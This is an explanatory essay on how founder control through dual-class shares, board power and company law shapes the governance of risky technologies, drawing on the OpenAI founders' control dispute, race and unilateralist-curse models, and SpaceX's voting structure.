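# How Founders Influence the Governance of Risky Emerging Technologies

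## What founder control is and why it matters for hazardous technology

Founder control is a founder's practical ability to decide what a company does when no one else can overrule or remove them. It can come from shares with extra votes, a position at the head of the company, or the loyalty of staff and investors the company needs. In most businesses, this mainly concerns investors, because a stubborn founder may waste their money. It affects many more people when the company builds a hazardous technology, meaning one whose failure or misuse can cause severe harm, including to people who never accepted the risk.

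Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are the most prominent current case. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026 with its founders keeping 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Three years earlier, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its co-founder and chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. The same issue arises wherever the public's safety from a dangerous product depends on a founder's judgement, whether the product is a submersible, a blood test or a satellite network.

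### Who decides in an ordinary company

Shareholders provide a company's capital, but they do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and oversees the company's plans. American company law is state law, and Delaware's is the most important. Under the State of Delaware's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Every other American state has an equivalent rule, according to the law-teaching site Open Casebook.

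Shareholders influence a company mainly by choosing its directors. Holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove one director or the whole board without giving a reason. However, if directors serve staggered terms, shareholders usually need to show cause, and if one class of shares elects its own directors, only that class can remove them without cause. The chief executive answers to the board, so a founder who is chief executive and also holds most of the votes can choose their own supervisors. The board can still dismiss such a founder, but the founder can then replace the board and return.

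A share usually carries both voting rights, which give its holder a say in company decisions, and cash-flow rights, which are a claim on profits. Dual-class shares separate the two by giving one class of shares more votes per share than another. If a company has 1,000 shares, and the founder holds 100 with ten votes each while the public holds 900 with one vote each, the founder has a claim to a tenth of the profits but holds 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or about 53%. A founder with ten-vote shares has a majority of the votes with any stake above one eleventh of the company, provided everyone else holds one-vote shares.

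Unequal voting rights are common among companies developing hazardous technology. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found that about 35% of companies listing in the United States in 2025 had them, up from roughly 10% in 2000, and that venture-backed, founder-led technology firms account for much of the recent increase. Elon Musk has about 42% of the cash-flow rights at the rocket company SpaceX and more than 80% of the votes.

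### Founders, hired chief executives and controlling investors

Founding a company does not confer any office under Delaware law. A hired chief executive gets authority from the board, which can take it away, and often owns little of the company. A controlling investor has the votes but may never have had an idea for a product or managed anyone. Delaware law treats stockholders as controlling if they hold a majority of the votes, have the right to choose most of the board, or hold at least a third of the votes and have enough managerial authority to give them equivalent power. Many founders who are still chief executives meet the third condition. Before the legislature wrote this test, judges relied on case law alone. According to *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025), Delaware's courts have alternated between deferring to founder-chief executives and widening the definition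 of control to examine their dealings more closely.

One person can fill all these roles. Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta and is a director, the chief executive and the controlling shareholder. When the investor James McRitchie sued over the company's conduct, he brought separate claims against Zuckerberg in each of the last three roles. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the judge, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024), noted that Zuckerberg held 13.6% of the equity and "hard majority control".

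Chief executives can also have power over boards through reputation. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) traces this power to a belief that nobody else could do the job as well, rather than to formal influence over who becomes a director. Founders are well placed to acquire that reputation. In practice, the board can replace a founder who has neither the reputation nor voting control.

Goshen and Hamdani argue in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* that entrepreneurs value control because it lets them pursue their vision as they see fit. They reject the usual picture of a controller looking for ways to take money from other shareholders. They define a vision as any business strategy that the entrepreneur genuinely believes will earn more than the market rate of return. The definition doesn't require the founder to be right, and it doesn't account for costs that fall outside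 the company.

### Who bears the harm

Directors owe the company and its shareholders two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and courts generally step in only for gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves. It also forbids them to break the law for profit and requires them to make a good-faith effort to see that the company complies with environmental, labour and criminal law. Within those limits, the business judgment rule gives them wide latitude. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes this rule as the centrepiece of the state's corporate law. Under it, a court will not second-guess a careful, good-faith decision by directors without a conflict of interest, even if the decision turns out to have been unwise.

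These rules protect investors but do much less about third-party harm, which is harm to people who are not owners, staff or customers of the company that causes it. Economists call this a negative externality. Laster gave the standard example of a factory that can use either a cheap, dirty process or an expensive, clean one. If it uses the dirty one, its owners get all of the extra profit but suffer only a small part of the pollution.

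The same arithmetic becomes more extreme with a hazardous technology. Suppose a company worth $20 billion could earn $100 million by releasing a product that has a one in a thousand chance of causing $500 billion of damage. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is $20 million and the release looks worthwhile to them. The expected damage is $500 million, five times the profit. No shareholder has cheated another, and the board may have followed every rule. A lawsuit afterwards could not fully compensate the victims, because the company could pay for only a twenty-fifth of the damage and money cannot repair some harms, such as deaths.

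McRitchie wanted the law to close this gap. Most of Meta's public shares belong to institutions with holdings across the whole economy, so he argued that directors should owe duties to shareholders as diversified investors, who lose when one company profits by damaging the rest. Laster dismissed the case, holding that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company and that the effective tools against externalities, such as regulation, lie outside corporate law. He drew on the writings of Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware. He acknowledged in a footnote, however, that Strine has since moved closer to the reformers, partly because economic elites use corporate power to weaken the political process that is supposed to produce regulation.

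The ruling still lets a board be careful. Laster wrote that directors can and should consider effects on society when these bear on the company's long-term value, since a corporate pariah will not prosper for long. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) defends that freedom because the opinion's broad wording might cast doubt on it. Company law thus gives the board much discretion over how cautious to be, and a founder who controls the board controls how it uses that discretion.

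A public benefit corporation, the form taken by Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, gives directors still more discretion. Delaware's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of these for-profit companies to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. But directors owe those affected people no duty under these provisions. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, a stake worth $2 million if that is less. Even then, an informed and disinterested decision stands unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest, so a founder whose whole fortune is in the company may take part in these decisions.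 The form therefore protects directors from their own investors when they choose caution, but it gives people living near a dangerous project no way to require that caution.

Some companies have a mission guardian, a body such as a foundation or trust that can override investors or managers to protect the company's stated purpose. Its decisions may cost investors money without benefiting the public. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how independent directors at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, with a mandate to protect its social mission, announced in 2021 that its Israeli licence would end. The parent company, Unilever, lost billions in market value. It then overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to go on selling indefinitely, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. Although the case did not involve hazardous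 technology, it shows that harm to shareholders does not always bring a public benefit.

A founder's influence on a hazardous technology therefore runs through a chain: an aim, the power to act on it, a decision to build, release or hold back, and the resulting harm or benefit. Checks may intervene at any link. McRitchie's allegations against Meta fit this chain. The aim was user engagement, which drives advertising revenue, and the power was Zuckerberg's majority of the votes. The decision was a refusal to change how Facebook's algorithm promoted reshared posts, although employees had noted in internal memos how much misinformation and violent content those posts contained. McRitchie alleged that this made politics coarser across Europe and Asia. The lawsuit was the check, but it failed at the first stage, where the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether the law offers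 a remedy.

### Shield or obstacle

Supporters of founder control argue that a careful company may not stay careful without it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this process "amoral drift", and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) sets out their reasoning. A "clean" company gives up some profit to avoid doing harm, so a bidder can offer to buy it at a premium, intending to raise profits by making it "dirty". Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, feels no responsibility for it and sells, even if most of them would prefer the company to stay clean. Directors who want to keep their seats anticipate such a bid and adopt the dirty strategy first. A founder with a majority of the votes can refuse the bid, and Hart and Zingales list dual-class shares among the ways a founder can keep a company clean.

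If a model is profitable but dangerous, someone has to be able to refuse to release it without losing their job. Anthropic's arrangements fit this reasoning. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people familiar with the matter who said the company was preparing extra votes to help insulate its founders from outside shareholder pressure.

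Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX’s supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, add that the realistic alternative to a founder may be a hired executive with no stake in the company, and millions of scattered shareholders too weak to supervise that executive. They cite Google's parent, Alphabet, where analysts spent years urging cuts to long-term projects, including the AI laboratory DeepMind, and the founders had enough votes to ignore them. This is good evidence that founders can resist the market for a decade, but weaker evidence about safety, because Sonnenfeld and Tian measure success by returns to shareholders, and the patience they admire helped make Alphabet a leader in the race to build more powerful AI.

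Musk has been blunt about wanting control. In remarks that Adams and Ferreira quote, he told investors in the carmaker Tesla that he did not feel comfortable "building a robot army here" if shareholders could then oust him on the advice of proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how to vote. Opponents of founder control could use the same remark to argue that others should be able to remove a person who is building a robot army.

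Critics of founder control argue mainly that a founder may be sincere, far-sighted and still wrong. Adams and Ferreira observe that any arrangement that protects the right visionaries will also protect the wrong ones. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* includes the example of a founder-chief executive who pursues a costly and fanciful vision and exposes the company to excessive risk. Directors and senior staff are best placed to notice such mistakes, but a founder with firm control can remove the directors. Even Sonnenfeld and Tian accept that the structure can be "downright disastrous", for instance when a controller spends heavily on glamorous projects outside his or her competence.

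McRitchie's argument failed in court, but it gives a further reason for doubt. Investors who own a little of everything bear some of the financial loss when one company harms the rest of the economy, whereas a founder whose fortune is in that company mostly does not. Shifting votes from those investors to the founder may silence the shareholders with the best financial reason to care about harm outside the company. At Meta's 2022 annual meeting, shareholders put forward four proposals about such harms, and the board opposed them all. Diversified investors would also be imperfect guardians of the public, however, because they gain when rival companies stop competing and raise their prices.

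This dispute can't be settled in the abstract, because each side compares the founder with a different alternative. A careful founder is an improvement on a market that punishes restraint, but is still a risk if the alternative is a board that would have caught a mistake. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds that AI companies also pay staff and suppliers in shares. Both groups want growth and can cripple a company by leaving, which a founder's extra votes can't prevent.

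The two positions are easier to reconcile if decisions to release a product are treated differently from decisions to hold it back. A founder who wrongly holds back a product can release it the next month, losing some money and delaying its benefits, but one who wrongly releases it may have no chance to correct the mistake. This is a reason to protect a founder's power to refuse while giving someone else stop authority, which is the recognised power to halt a development, release or use, when the founder wants to go ahead. A majority of share votes gives a founder the same power over both kinds of decision, and a company's other documents may not distinguish between them either. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's arrangements to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but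 potentially dangerous model.

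## Why founders build technologies they call dangerous

Founders who call a technology dangerous and build it anyway usually argue that someone less careful would otherwise build it first. OpenAI's founders made this argument to one another in emails between 2015 and 2018, then fell out over which of them they could trust to control the technology. Many of the emails became public after Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case left an unusually full record of what OpenAI's founders said they wanted.

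### A shared fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, told Musk he thought humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him as writing that, in that case, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis that was working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Altman suggested a rival project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

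Musk's objection to Google was partly personal. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. A decade later, he recalled a private conversation with Google co-founder Larry Page for the jury at the OpenAI trial. By Musk's account, Page said it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity so long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for objecting. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk gave this insult as the reason OpenAI exists.

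OpenAI's founders planned early on for the possibility that they might build something too dangerous to release. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people (himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires) decide what counted as using it for the good of the world when that was unclear. Musk agreed. In a November email, which OpenAI (2024) later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The board could therefore have stopped a release, but its members would have been Altman, Musk, their co-founder Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders elected by the board, so the arrangement was better suited to restraining a reckless researcher than a reckless founder.

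### Musk's terms and the "Honest Thoughts" email

In 2017 the founders concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money. That July, Sutskever estimated that they could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. Donations had fallen far short of that. OpenAI (2024), in its first public account of the dispute, reported donations of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Musk, Sutskever and a fourth founder, Greg Brockman, agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and then had to settle who would control it.

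According to a text exchange on 4 September between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, Musk wanted 50 to 60% of the equity. In an email on 13 September, he proposed to appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to 12 or even 16 members. At 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, the least he was comfortable with. According to OpenAI, he also said he would need to be chief executive.

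Under the terms in that email, Musk's control might not have been temporary. He would have appointed four of the first seven directors, and no one could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore have blocked a new one, and Musk's majority could have shrunk only with his own appointees' consent. A founder could offer these terms sincerely intending to give up control and still be able to keep it.

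Sutskever and Brockman had told Zilis in August that they would not accept one person having absolute control of AGI. On 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it mattered a great deal to him. They recalled that he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying he hated the job. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead.

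They also disputed Musk's assurance that their greatest power over him was their freedom to leave. They reasoned that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it.

Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", meaning what he was really trying to achieve. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. They criticised themselves for not pressing the question of control. The prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from doing so, because they had thought their equity was good enough.

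Musk replied within minutes that this was the final straw and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Privately, according to Zilis's notes, he had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman and wanted ten days away to think. In January 2018 Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, they refused, and he left the board in February.

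### Two accounts in court

Musk told the jury in 2026 that his demand for initial control of OpenAI made sense because he was providing almost all the money, and that his control would have faded as others invested. He compared OpenAI with Tesla, where he said his initial majority had shrunk to about 15% (Newsday, 2026). Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026) adds that he dismissed the for-profit talks as "brainstorming" and said his co-founders had gone back on an agreement. In his view, they wanted a for-profit company in which they would own as much as possible.

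Brockman and Altman both testified that Musk wanted control of OpenAI. Brockman said that at a meeting in August 2017, Musk argued that his business experience entitled him to a majority stake. Musk also said that he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars, and that he would decide when to give up full control. When the others proposed a division of equity he disliked, he said "I decline", picked up a painting of a Tesla that Sutskever had made for him and stormed out, according to Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026). Altman testified that Musk first suggested taking 90% of the equity, as Hairsine (2026) reported in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*.

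Altman also said that Musk had promised to hold control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. According to Altman's testimony, as reported in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to that control if he died, and he answered that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman told the court that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. But Fortune (2026) noted that he and Musk had both sought to be chief executive.

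Some of these claims are better supported than others. Emails and texts from the time document the majority stake and the four board seats, and Musk conceded both in court. The remarks about Mars and his children come from opponents with a great deal to lose, including Brockman, whose stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion when he testified.

### What the record shows about motives

The evidence for why each man acted is weaker than the evidence for what he asked for. Altman told the court it was his "belief" that Musk wanted long-term control, according to Quartz (2026). Musk's charge that the others wanted to get rich is also an inference. It fits Altman least well, since he has repeatedly said he has no direct stake in OpenAI, although he confirmed an indirect one through Y Combinator.

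Even private notes can be interpreted in different ways. Brockman wrote in a 2017 diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November he wrote that he could not say he was committed to the nonprofit, because if OpenAI became a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie". Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that these notes could support a finding that he intended to deceive Musk, in a passage reproduced by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) argues that Brockman was explaining why he should not accept Musk's terms and then break them. He also wrote in the same notes that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

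The founders raised the danger of AI in private, years before they had a product to advertise, and nothing in their emails suggests that they were pretending to fear it. But someone who believes that most people would misuse AGI has a reason to want control of it, and that reason grows stronger as his fear grows. Sutskever and Brockman noticed this in Musk, who had helped found OpenAI to keep one man from controlling AGI and then asked for terms that could have let him control it himself.

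### Testing "better us than them"

Altman's argument of May 2015 has two premises: that someone will build the technology whatever the founder does, and that the founder would build it more safely than whoever else might get there first. Even if both are true, it does not follow that the founder should enter the race, because a new competitor may make everyone hurry.

A simple calculation shows what the argument needs. Let *r_o* be the risk of catastrophe if a rival leads and *r_f* the risk if the founder leads. Let *q* be the chance that the founder's entry changes who leads, and *d* the risk added by a faster race. If the founder stays out, the risk is *r_o*. If the founder enters, it is

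(1 − *q*) × *r_o* + *q* × *r_f* + *d*.

Subtracting one from the other shows that entry lowers the risk only if

*q* × (*r_o* − *r_f*) > *d*.

Suppose the founder has a 20% chance of displacing the rival, a rival's lead carries a 20% risk, the founder's lead carries a 15% risk, and the founder's entry speeds up the race, adding 2 percentage points. The chance of displacing the rival reduces the expected risk by 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 percentage point, which is less than the 2 points added by the faster race. Entry therefore raises the total risk from 20% to 21%, even though the founder is safer than the rival. To break even, the founder would need either a 40% chance of taking the lead or a risk of 10%.

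The numbers are invented. Nobody can measure the real ones, so the founder has to estimate all four, and overconfidence about either winning or being careful makes entry look better. A founder in this example who estimated *q* at 0.5 would calculate a benefit of 2.5 points and go ahead.

Musk's emails contain something close to an estimate of *q*. In February 2018 he wrote that even with Tesla's backing, the chance of being a counterweight to Google was small, though not zero. By December he put the probability that OpenAI would be relevant, without dramatic change, at 0%. If *q* is zero, the benefit in the inequality disappears and any acceleration makes entry harmful. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, had warned Musk in January 2018 that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing its research, it might make things worse by giving Google its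 advances for free.

Defenders of entry can reply that a careful company may do good without leading. It might share safety research, train people who later work elsewhere or show regulators what is feasible. If its presence makes the rival safer by an amount *b*, the left side of the inequality gains a term, (1 − *q*) × *b*. In the example above, entry would then do more good than harm once *b* exceeded 1.25 percentage points. I think this is a better argument than Altman's for founding a safety-minded laboratory. It does not require the founder to be first or even to build the most powerful systems.

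*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat followed the same reasoning in 1939. Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion, and at first he resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

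### The unilateralist's curse

Rotblat correctly assumed that other scientists could make the same disclosure. When several people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value tends to take it, even if all of them want only the common good. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overvalues the item.

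In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and each person approves if the estimate is above zero. Suppose a harmful action has a true value of −1, and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A person approves by mistake only when the error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. If five people judge independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one approves is 58%. If the action needs a majority of the five, the chance that it is approved falls to 3%.

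Founder control removes the need for a majority inside a company. Five independent directors voting by majority would approve a harmful release 3% of the time, while a founder who can overrule them would approve it 16% of the time. If five companies could each make the release, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 58% if a founder decides alone at each company, and about 15% if five independent directors vote at each.

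Real directors are rarely so independent. They read the same internal reports, and many owe their seats to the founder. People also tend to join a company because they already share its founder's view of the technology. The table shows how the result changes when the five judges' errors are correlated, with the true value still at −1.

| Correlation between errors | One judge decides | At least one of five approves | A majority of five approves |
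|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (independent) | 16% | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 41% | 11% |
| 1 (identical) | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The curse is milder across companies when founders' errors are correlated, because five founders who make the same mistake are no more dangerous than one. But correlation between a founder's judgment and the board's makes the board less useful. If its members always reach the same conclusions as the founder, the board gives no protection, whatever its formal powers.

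Discussion can lower or raise the risk of a mistaken approval. If five independent judges pool their estimates and act on the average, the risk drops to about 1%, which is lower than with a majority vote. If they talk until everyone adopts the founder's estimate, the risk returns to 16%. Bostrom and colleagues regard sharing data and reasoning as a first defence, but they note that the people involved may not know who the others are, that sharing the information may itself be the dangerous act, and that well-informed people often still disagree.

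They also propose that founders can reduce this risk on their own by requiring a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of their model, the best threshold rises from zero for a lone decision-maker to 0.54 when two people can act and 1 when four can. If four people used a threshold of 1 in the example above, the chance of a harmful action would fall from about 50% to 9%. But this works only if the founder recognises the situation and the others show similar restraint.

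The curse also applies to vetoes. If an action's true value is +1 and any of five people can block it, someone will 58% of the time. Giving many separate bodies a veto would therefore prevent much useful work, though a mistaken refusal can usually be reversed.

The model applies only partly to OpenAI's founding because Bostrom and his co-authors assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, while founders who say "better us than them" are claiming that it matters who acts. The model fits better when deciding whether anyone should release a particular system yet. Still, a founder's belief that they would be the safest leader is also an uncertain estimate, and the people who rate themselves most highly are the most likely to start companies.

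### How a race erodes caution

The term *d* in the inequality stands for the extra risk from competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this risk as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system avoids disaster with probability *s*. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a larger μ means that skill matters more relative to risk-taking. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, and disaster at 0, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as disaster.

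If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each weighs two effects of cutting safety slightly. The cut raises its chance of winning, which matters more when enmity is high, but makes disaster likelier if it does win. The two effects balance when

*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*),

where *n* is the number of teams and *s* cannot exceed 1. With μ at 1 and *e* at 0.5, two teams both choose full safety. A third team brings the risk of disaster to 33%, and a fourth to 50%. Two teams that hate each other completely also reach 50%.

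The risk rises when teams know more about one another, a result that *Racing to the Precipice* describes as surprising. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader can be cautious only in proportion to its lead, because a close rival would otherwise cut corners and overtake it. In the example with two teams and moderate enmity, full information raises the risk from zero to about 42%. OpenAI's founders did watch their competitors. In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk estimates of how many graphics processors Google, Facebook and DeepMind each had.

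The percentages depend on strong assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that there is a single winner and a single finish, that safety work always slows a team down, and that no government intervenes. It also gives every team the same values, so it cannot represent a founder who is more careful than the rest. But it does suggest that if caution slows a team down, a lower *r_f* comes with a lower *q*, so the founder who would be safest in the lead is also less likely to get there.

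Founder control makes rivalry between companies personal, because how bad a rival's victory seems depends heavily on who runs the company. Musk wrote about DeepMind as though its success would be a disaster. Brockman saw the danger in this thinking and told Musk in January 2018 that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should not risk destroying the world in a close race. OpenAI later said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid such a race. After the board dismissed Altman in 2023, the remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, according to Sutskever's testimony in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The merger did not happen, and quarrels among OpenAI's founders have added competitors. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving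 OpenAI in 2024.

### Wealth or control

Founders of ordinary companies also have to decide how much control to give up. A growing company needs investors and skilled employees, who usually want shares and a say in return. The business scholar Noam Wasserman examined 6,130 American start-ups in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017). He found that companies were worth less when their founders still controlled the board or were chief executive, and each additional level of control was associated with a valuation 17 to 22% lower. Part of the reason may be that founders of the most promising companies lose more control, since those companies attract investors with the bargaining power to demand board seats. But the pattern fits Wasserman's view that most founders must choose between being rich and being in charge.

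OpenAI's founders faced the same choice with more at stake. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that to work with him they would give up equity and personal control, and even make themselves easy to fire, but they would not give him control of AGI. Musk wanted both equity and control. According to OpenAI, he said he needed the equity only to pay for a city on Mars.

Founders who believe their technology is dangerous have more reason to keep control of the company, since they may believe that a buyer would endanger everyone. That belief may be correct, but a founder who simply likes being in charge can give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart from a demand for votes. A better test is whether the founder will accept a binding limit, such as a sunset clause, which ends extra voting power after a set time or event. By Altman's account, Musk failed that test in 2017 when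 he refused to put his promise in a contract.

SpaceX has tied some of Musk's potential wealth and voting power to his goal of settling Mars. In January 2026 its board approved an award of 200 million shares with extra votes, which he will receive if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars.

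## How share structures keep founders in charge

Musk can vote the shares in his Mars settlement award before he earns them. The award covers a billion shares after a five-for-one stock split, and a second award, which depends on building data centres in space, adds 302 million. Together with his other stock, these shares gave him 82.3% of the votes when SpaceX went public in June 2026. Those votes also give him control over a frontier AI company, because SpaceX has owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since February 2026.

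### How ten votes a share produce a majority

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *e* of a company's shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else owns the remaining 1 − *e*, with one vote each. The founder's share of the vote is

10*e* / (10*e* + 1 − *e*).

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder with a fraction *e* of the equity holds a majority of the votes when 10*e* is greater than 1 − *e*. The threshold is therefore one eleventh of the equity, or about 9.1%. A 5% stake carries 34% of the votes, a 20% stake 71% and a 42.5% stake 88%. With *m* votes a share instead of ten, the threshold is 1/(*m* + 1), so twenty-vote shares would lower it to 4.8%.

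Founders lose little control by selling shares, even though each share normally drops to one vote when sold. A founder who sells down from 42.5% of the equity to 20% gives up more than half of their claim on profits but only 17 percentage points of the vote.

### Why SpaceX's figure is lower than the formula's

To Vima's *SpaceX IPO is designed to keep Musk in absolute control* put Musk's holding at 42.5% of the equity and 83.8% of the votes. The formula gives 88% of the votes because it assumes that all of the founder's shares carry ten votes and that nobody else's do, neither of which is true at SpaceX. The table uses the share counts in SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), plus the extra shares that its banks had an option to buy.

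| Holder | Class A shares (one vote) | Class B shares (ten votes) | Total votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Musk | 0.85 billion | 5.22 billion | 53.0 billion |
| Everyone else | 6.61 billion | 0.48 billion | 11.4 billion |

Musk therefore has 53.0 billion of 64.4 billion votes, or about 82%. The other holders' Class B shares account for most of the gap. If those shares carried one vote each, he would have 88% of the votes. The table includes the 1.3 billion award shares he has yet to earn. He can vote about 46% of SpaceX's stock when these are counted, but he owns only about 40% without them.

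News reports gave several other figures for Musk's share of the votes. In April, before SpaceX had settled its terms, The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported 79%. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported 85.1%, which was his share before the offering and included 350 million shares that he had options to buy. With those shares counted, he would have had 84.4% after the offering. Without them, the prospectus gave 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks bought all the extra shares, which they did, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

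A merger with Tesla would reduce Musk's voting percentage but extend his control to Tesla. Mullick (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk*, reported an estimate that he would still have a majority. This would give him the security at Tesla that he told investors he wanted before building a "robot army". Both boards have set up special committees, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. In early December the companies had not agreed terms, and EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) noted that a deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares.

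### What SpaceX's other terms take from an objecting investor

If a pension fund that owns SpaceX shares believed Musk was about to release a dangerous AI model, it would lose any ordinary vote against him even if every other shareholder joined it, because together they hold only 17.7% of the votes. SpaceX's charter, its bylaws and Texas law also restrict what the fund could do without winning a vote.

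At most companies, a shareholder could ask the board to dismiss the chief executive, but SpaceX's board can't dismiss Musk. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as director, chairman or chief executive, and he holds 91.6% of the Class B shares. Fortune (2026) reported that pension funds had complained that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to be removed.

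Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five of the present eight, and only they can dismiss Musk. He controls both decisions as long as he holds a majority of the class, whatever his share of the total vote. The other holders have about 477 million Class B shares, so he could sell down to just above that number and keep his majority, with about 3.6% of the company and about 22% of all votes. He could even sell every share he owns outright, because the award shares alone would give him 73% of the class. He must stay employed to earn those shares, but their votes would let him block his own dismissal.

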